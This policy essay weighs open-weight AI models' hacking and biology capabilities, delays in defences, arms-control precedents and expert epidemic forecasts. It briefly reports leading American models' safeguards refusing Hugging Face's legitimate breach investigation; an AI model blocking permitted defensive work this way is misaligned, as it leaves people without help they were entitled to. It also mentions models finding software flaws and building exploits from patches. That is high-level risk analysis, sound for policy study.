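Criminals and terrorists gain most from open-weight models. For each open-weight model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between the release of the first publicly available closed model with the same score and the publication of the open model's weights. The delay was 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot published on November 4, and two to six months for several other major releases since 2024. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, came out on December 1 with a delay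 of 175 days. Kimi therefore matches a closed model from early September, and Ergo matches one from early June. If Chinese developers alone had withheld their weights, the best open model today would be about three months less advanced.

These figures leave out models that companies have finished but not released. If American companies hold models back for longer, as Anthropic has begun to do, open models will seem to catch up faster even if the real gap is growing.

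Hacking ability appears to spread a little more slowly than general ability. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the group's findings, put the delay for hacking at six to seven months, compared with the average of four months Epoch AI had found for general ability. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hacking separately. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the delay at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

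Ferguson cites an estimate, which he attributes to Anthropic, that open-weight developers and others would match Mythos within six to 18 months. There is now enough evidence to check it. Anthropic announced the first version, Mythos Preview, on April 7. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic's best public model until then had found about 500 unknown flaws in open-source software, while Mythos Preview could find tens of thousands.

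An open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, seems to have caught up with Anthropic's Mythos in about seven months. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on December 8, reports that Kimi and the version of Mythos released in June performed about equally well at breaking into three simulated networks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes the June version as only a modest improvement on Mythos Preview in hacking tests, so Kimi has probably matched the Preview too. The early end of Anthropic's range was about right. Three simulated networks are limited evidence, though, and neither model completed AISI's hardest one.

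Moonshot had made some effort to avoid this by cutting hacking data before it published the weights, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. This voluntary step may have made Kimi less dangerous, but Kimi still reached the level that alarmed finance ministers in April.

Nobody has measured the delay for biology in the same way, and AISI warns against applying its hacking results to other abilities. If the timetable were the same, open-weight models would now be about as helpful in biology as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic thinks has probably crossed its threshold for helping people who have basic training make known weapons. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models it used for comparison.

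Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier models within a year. If that still holds, someone could run a model as capable as Mythos Preview at home by about April 2027, and cloud companies' checks on their customers would no longer help.

### When defences might be ready

Software companies can fix a flaw in hours, but open-source projects often publish the corrected code before the update reaches users. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3, another open-weight model from Z.AI, could use such fixes for the Firefox browser to produce working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each.

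The backlog would also take longer to clear than the warning time allows. About six weeks after it announced Mythos Preview, Anthropic had reported only 7 per cent of the possible flaws the model had identified. At that pace, reporting the rest would take another 20 months, nearly three times as long as it took an open-weight model to catch up. The pace has probably improved since, but maintainers still have to write the fixes.

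Open-weight models also help defenders. When the AI company Hugging Face investigated a breach involving OpenAI's models, safeguards on leading American models blocked its requests for help, so the company used GLM-5.2. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) also reports that Z.AI is letting open-source maintainers scan their code with its models. Limiting the publication of open-weight models would remove some of this help.

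Replacing encryption will take much longer. In March 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to plan the change by 2028, upgrade their most important systems by 2031 and finish by 2035. The discoveries that led US officials to urge a faster switch in November may bring those dates forward. Even after the switch, attackers could read encrypted files they had copied before it.

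The obstacle to screening DNA orders is mostly political, because the software exists and many large suppliers already use it. In May 2025 President Trump gave officials 90 days to replace the federal screening rules, and they missed the deadline. A determined government could probably have a working screening law within a year or two.

In 2021 the G7 countries backed a plan to have a vaccine ready for authorisation within 100 days of identifying a new pandemic threat, less than a third of the time it took for Covid-19. Meeting this target would save many lives, but people would still be unprotected for more than three months, and manufacturers would then have to make billions of doses.

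### How long agreements take

The United States and the Soviet Union took 27 years to limit their own nuclear arsenals. Their earlier treaties restricted tests and the spread of weapons to other countries, but not the number of weapons either side could build.

| Starting point | Agreement | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| First atomic bombs, 1945 | Partial ban on nuclear tests, 1963 | 18 years |
| First atomic bombs, 1945 | Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 23 years |
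| First atomic bombs, 1945 | First limits on American and Soviet missiles and missile defences, 1972 | 27 years |
| The United States gives up biological weapons, 1969 | Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Under 3 years |
| Scientists report the ozone hole, 1985 | Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals, 1987 | About 2 years |
| Governments agree to discuss autonomous weapons, 2013 | Agreement to start developing rules, 2026 | 13 years, with no rules yet |

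The agreements reached quickly covered biological weapons and ozone-destroying gases, which the main parties could do without. The talks on autonomous weapons are the closest comparison for a broad limit on AI, because the leading armies want those weapons. If the experts in those talks meet their new deadline, they will finish a text in late 2028, 15 years after the process began.

Ferguson may be right that China has more reason to negotiate early than the Soviet Union had. But an agreement also needs the United States, which currently leads in AI and opposes limits more openly than China does.

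A narrow agreement on biology could plausibly be negotiated as quickly as the ban on biological weapons. If talks began now, the two countries would then sign in the spring of 2029. At the current rate, open-weight models would by that time match closed models from the second half of 2028. The agreement could restrict only open-weight models released later.

### What the expert forecasts add up to

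*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 people with strong forecasting records. It asked how likely people were to cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. The median expert put the chance at 0.3 per cent, and higher if AI had reached certain levels of ability.

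If the chance of an event is *h* each year, the chance of avoiding it is 1 − *h* for one year and (1 − *h*)^*T* for *T* years. The chance of at least one event in *T* years is therefore 1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*. The table applies this formula to the survey, assuming that the risk stays the same from year to year.

| Assumption | One year | Five years | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 1.5% | 3.0% |
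| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% | 7.3% | 14.0% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% | 6.1% | 11.8% |
| The same, but with safeguards | 0.4% | 2.0% | 3.9% |

The safeguards include closed weights for frontier models, protection against tricks that get round a model's refusals, and laws requiring DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. The experts estimated their effect for the influenza assumption, not for the virology test, so the difference between 1.5 and 0.4 per cent does not measure how much safeguards reduce the risk.

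AI has already met the condition for the highest figure. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey, found with SecureBio that OpenAI's o3 could match a top team on the virology test by April 2025. Most participants had not expected that until after 2030. Taken literally, the experts' answers imply a current risk of 1.5 per cent a year.

A later survey gives good reason not to take the first survey's estimates literally. Parry and colleagues questioned their 77 forecasters and experts after o3 had passed the test, and the median answer was still 0.3 per cent. It fell to 0.2 per cent among the 65 who answered again after learning that AI had helped novices less than expected in the Active Site laboratory trial. The question was slightly broader, since it also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. If the test result made an epidemic five times as likely, this group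 should have given a much higher number. The experts in the first survey may have expected an AI that could pass the test to be far more useful in a laboratory than o3 turned out to be.

Practical results affected the forecasts more. The group put the risk at 0.7 per cent if, in a repeat of the trial, 25 per cent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without it. If half of the participants succeeded, the group's estimate rose to 1.3 per cent, close to the first survey's answer for influenza. But the group expected only 7 per cent of novices with AI to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11 per cent in 2030.

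An annual risk of 0.2 to 0.7 per cent seems the most defensible estimate for now, which means 1.0 to 3.5 per cent over five years. Current models give better advice than those in the trial, but no published trial has shown a fivefold effect in the laboratory. Both ends of the range are medians of widely differing estimates. Before learning the trial's results, a quarter of Parry and colleagues' respondents put the risk at 0.005 per cent or less, while another quarter put it at 1 per cent or more.

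The forecasts also cover more than AI-assisted terrorism, including laboratory accidents, and they would count an epidemic that killed 100,000 people. Covid-19 killed at least 7 million, so the chance of another disaster on that scale must be lower than the figures in the table.

### How much of the risk comes from having no agreement?

The absence of an agreement adds only the risk that an agreement would have removed. In the influenza example, safeguards reduce the yearly risk by 0.85 percentage points, from 1.25 to 0.4 per cent. Companies and national laws might provide some of those safeguards anyway, and an agreement might fail to provide others. The calculation below assumes first that an agreement would achieve a tenth of the reduction, then that it would achieve half.

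| Share of the reduction due to an agreement | Yearly risk with an agreement | Five-year risk with an agreement | Five-year risk without one | Risk added by having no agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 1.17% | 5.7% | 6.1% | 0.4 points |
| One half | 0.83% | 4.1% | 6.1% | 2.0 points |

On these assumptions, the lack of an agreement adds between 0.4 and 2 percentage points to the chance of a large epidemic over five years. The assumed starting risk is probably too high for today's models. If the current risk is 0.7 per cent a year and safeguards would reduce it to 0.4 per cent, the same two shares give increases of about 0.15 and 0.7 percentage points over five years.

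No survey has established how much of the risk comes from the absence of arms control. The share is probably highest for closed weights, which neither country can secure alone, and lower for filters and DNA screening, which each country can require at home.

An agreement would also remove less risk if it came late. If one that achieved half the reduction arrived two years into the five-year period, it would remove 1.2 percentage points instead of 2.0, leaving a total risk of 4.9 per cent instead of 4.1.

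For an epidemic as deadly as Covid-19, assuming a toll of 7 million, 0.4 points of added risk would mean 28,000 expected deaths, and 2.0 points would mean 140,000. For an epidemic that only just met the survey's threshold, the figures would be 400 and 2,000. The case for an agreement therefore depends heavily on how bad the worst epidemics could be, which neither survey covered.

### Why economic risk is harder to estimate

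Parry and colleagues' threshold of $1 trillion applies only to damage from disease, so their forecast can't be used to estimate the risk of a cyberattack or a market crash. The Bank of England describes how an AI-driven attack on finance might spread but gives no probabilities.

Serious financial crises are already fairly common. The United States has had three severe banking crises since 1900, in 1907, the early 1930s and 2008. That is about 2.4 per cent a year, or 11 per cent over five years, without any added risk from AI. If AI raised the yearly risk by half a percentage point, decades of records would not be enough to detect the change.

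People would also disagree about what to count. If AI shares fell and a recession followed, the cause might be AI, or it might be high interest rates and too much debt. An epidemic usually has one pathogen that scientists can identify, while a financial crisis has many causes. A forecast of a crash could also help cause one, because investors who believed it would sell at once. A useful survey would have to ask about each route to catastrophe separately, with a fixed measure of damage such as a 5 per cent fall in national output.

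### Will the window close?

Each new generation of AI may bring a new period of danger. Banks could fix every flaw that Mythos Preview can find and still be exposed to flaws that its successors find. Software might eventually become safe if developers used AI to remove flaws faster than they introduced new ones. Biological risk is less likely to end this way, because nobody can make the human body immune to every possible virus.

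Contributors to the collection from Perry World House and RAND disagree about when the danger would end. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, thinks the danger comes mainly from the uncertain period before artificial general intelligence, when governments may misjudge what their rivals can do. A faster and more open race might be safer because it would shorten that period. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, argues that speed itself is the danger because it encourages companies and countries to cut corners. In his view, the worst years are still ahead because the consequences of cutting corners get worse as AI improves.

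James Fearon, another political scientist, doubts that even very advanced AI would let one nuclear power safely attack another. He is more concerned that it could put weapons of mass destruction within reach of individuals and small groups. His argument is most relevant to an engineered pandemic, and it gives no reason to expect the danger to fall when the race between the two countries ends. Kreps's argument is more persuasive for wars between states than for terrorism, since a terrorist can attack without misjudging anyone's progress.

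A long period of moderate risk may matter more than a short period of high risk if the danger never ends. At 1.25 per cent a year, the chance of a large epidemic over five years is 6.1 per cent, while at 0.4 per cent a year, the level the experts expected with safeguards, the chance over 30 years is 11.3 per cent. Safeguards would therefore have to last for decades.

Agreements often don't last that long. Since New START expired in February, no treaty has limited the US or Russian nuclear arsenal. Kimball (2026) wrote in September, in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, that the Trump administration had promised a new era of nuclear arms control but had failed to engage constructively with Russia or China. A danger that many people thought was under control has partly returned after more than 50 years of negotiated limits.

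### Would a disaster bring an agreement?

People who doubt that governments will act in time sometimes expect a disaster to change governments' minds, as the Cuban missile crisis is supposed to have done. The United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war in October 1962, agreed to set up a hotline the following June, and signed the partial test ban in August. Ferguson says the arms limitation treaties came after the crisis, but he doesn't claim that it caused them.

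The Cuban missile crisis probably hastened the test ban, although negotiators had been working on one since 1958. But it may also have led to larger arsenals. A Soviet diplomat, Vasily Kuznetsov, reportedly told an American official afterwards that the United States would never be able to do this to his country again. The Soviet Union built missiles rapidly for the rest of the decade, and the world's nuclear stockpile kept growing until 1986. If the crisis convinced Soviet leaders that they had to catch up before they could negotiate, it may have delayed the arms limits of 1972.

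Later disasters also had mixed results.

| Disaster | What governments did next | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Anthrax letters, autumn 2001 | The United States tried to end the talks on biological inspections | About 2 months |
| Financial crisis, September 2008 | Regulators agreed that banks must hold more capital | About 2 years |
| Chernobyl nuclear accident, April 1986 | A convention required countries to report nuclear accidents that could affect others | 5 months |
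| Covid-19, from early 2020 | Members of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement without the United States | 5 years |

Chernobyl led to an agreement faster than the other disasters that produced one. Its cause was clear, and the remedy required little of governments. An engineered pandemic might not meet either condition. Scientists and governments still disagree about how Covid-19 began, and the dispute has worsened US-China relations. Investigators might never learn whether AI had helped an attacker, and each government would have an incentive to blame a model from the other country. If an AI agent shut down a payment system, the incident would leave better evidence, so it seems more likely to lead to an agreement.

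The forecasts also give governments a reason not to wait for a disaster before negotiating limits. Even at 1.25 per cent a year, the average wait for a large epidemic would be 80 years. Smaller scares are more frequent, but those of 2026 have led only to voluntary measures in the United States. If a worse scare makes both governments willing to accept limits, they may not stay willing for long. The test-ban negotiators could move quickly in 1963 because they had already spent nearly five years on the terms, while American and Chinese officials have not yet published a draft.
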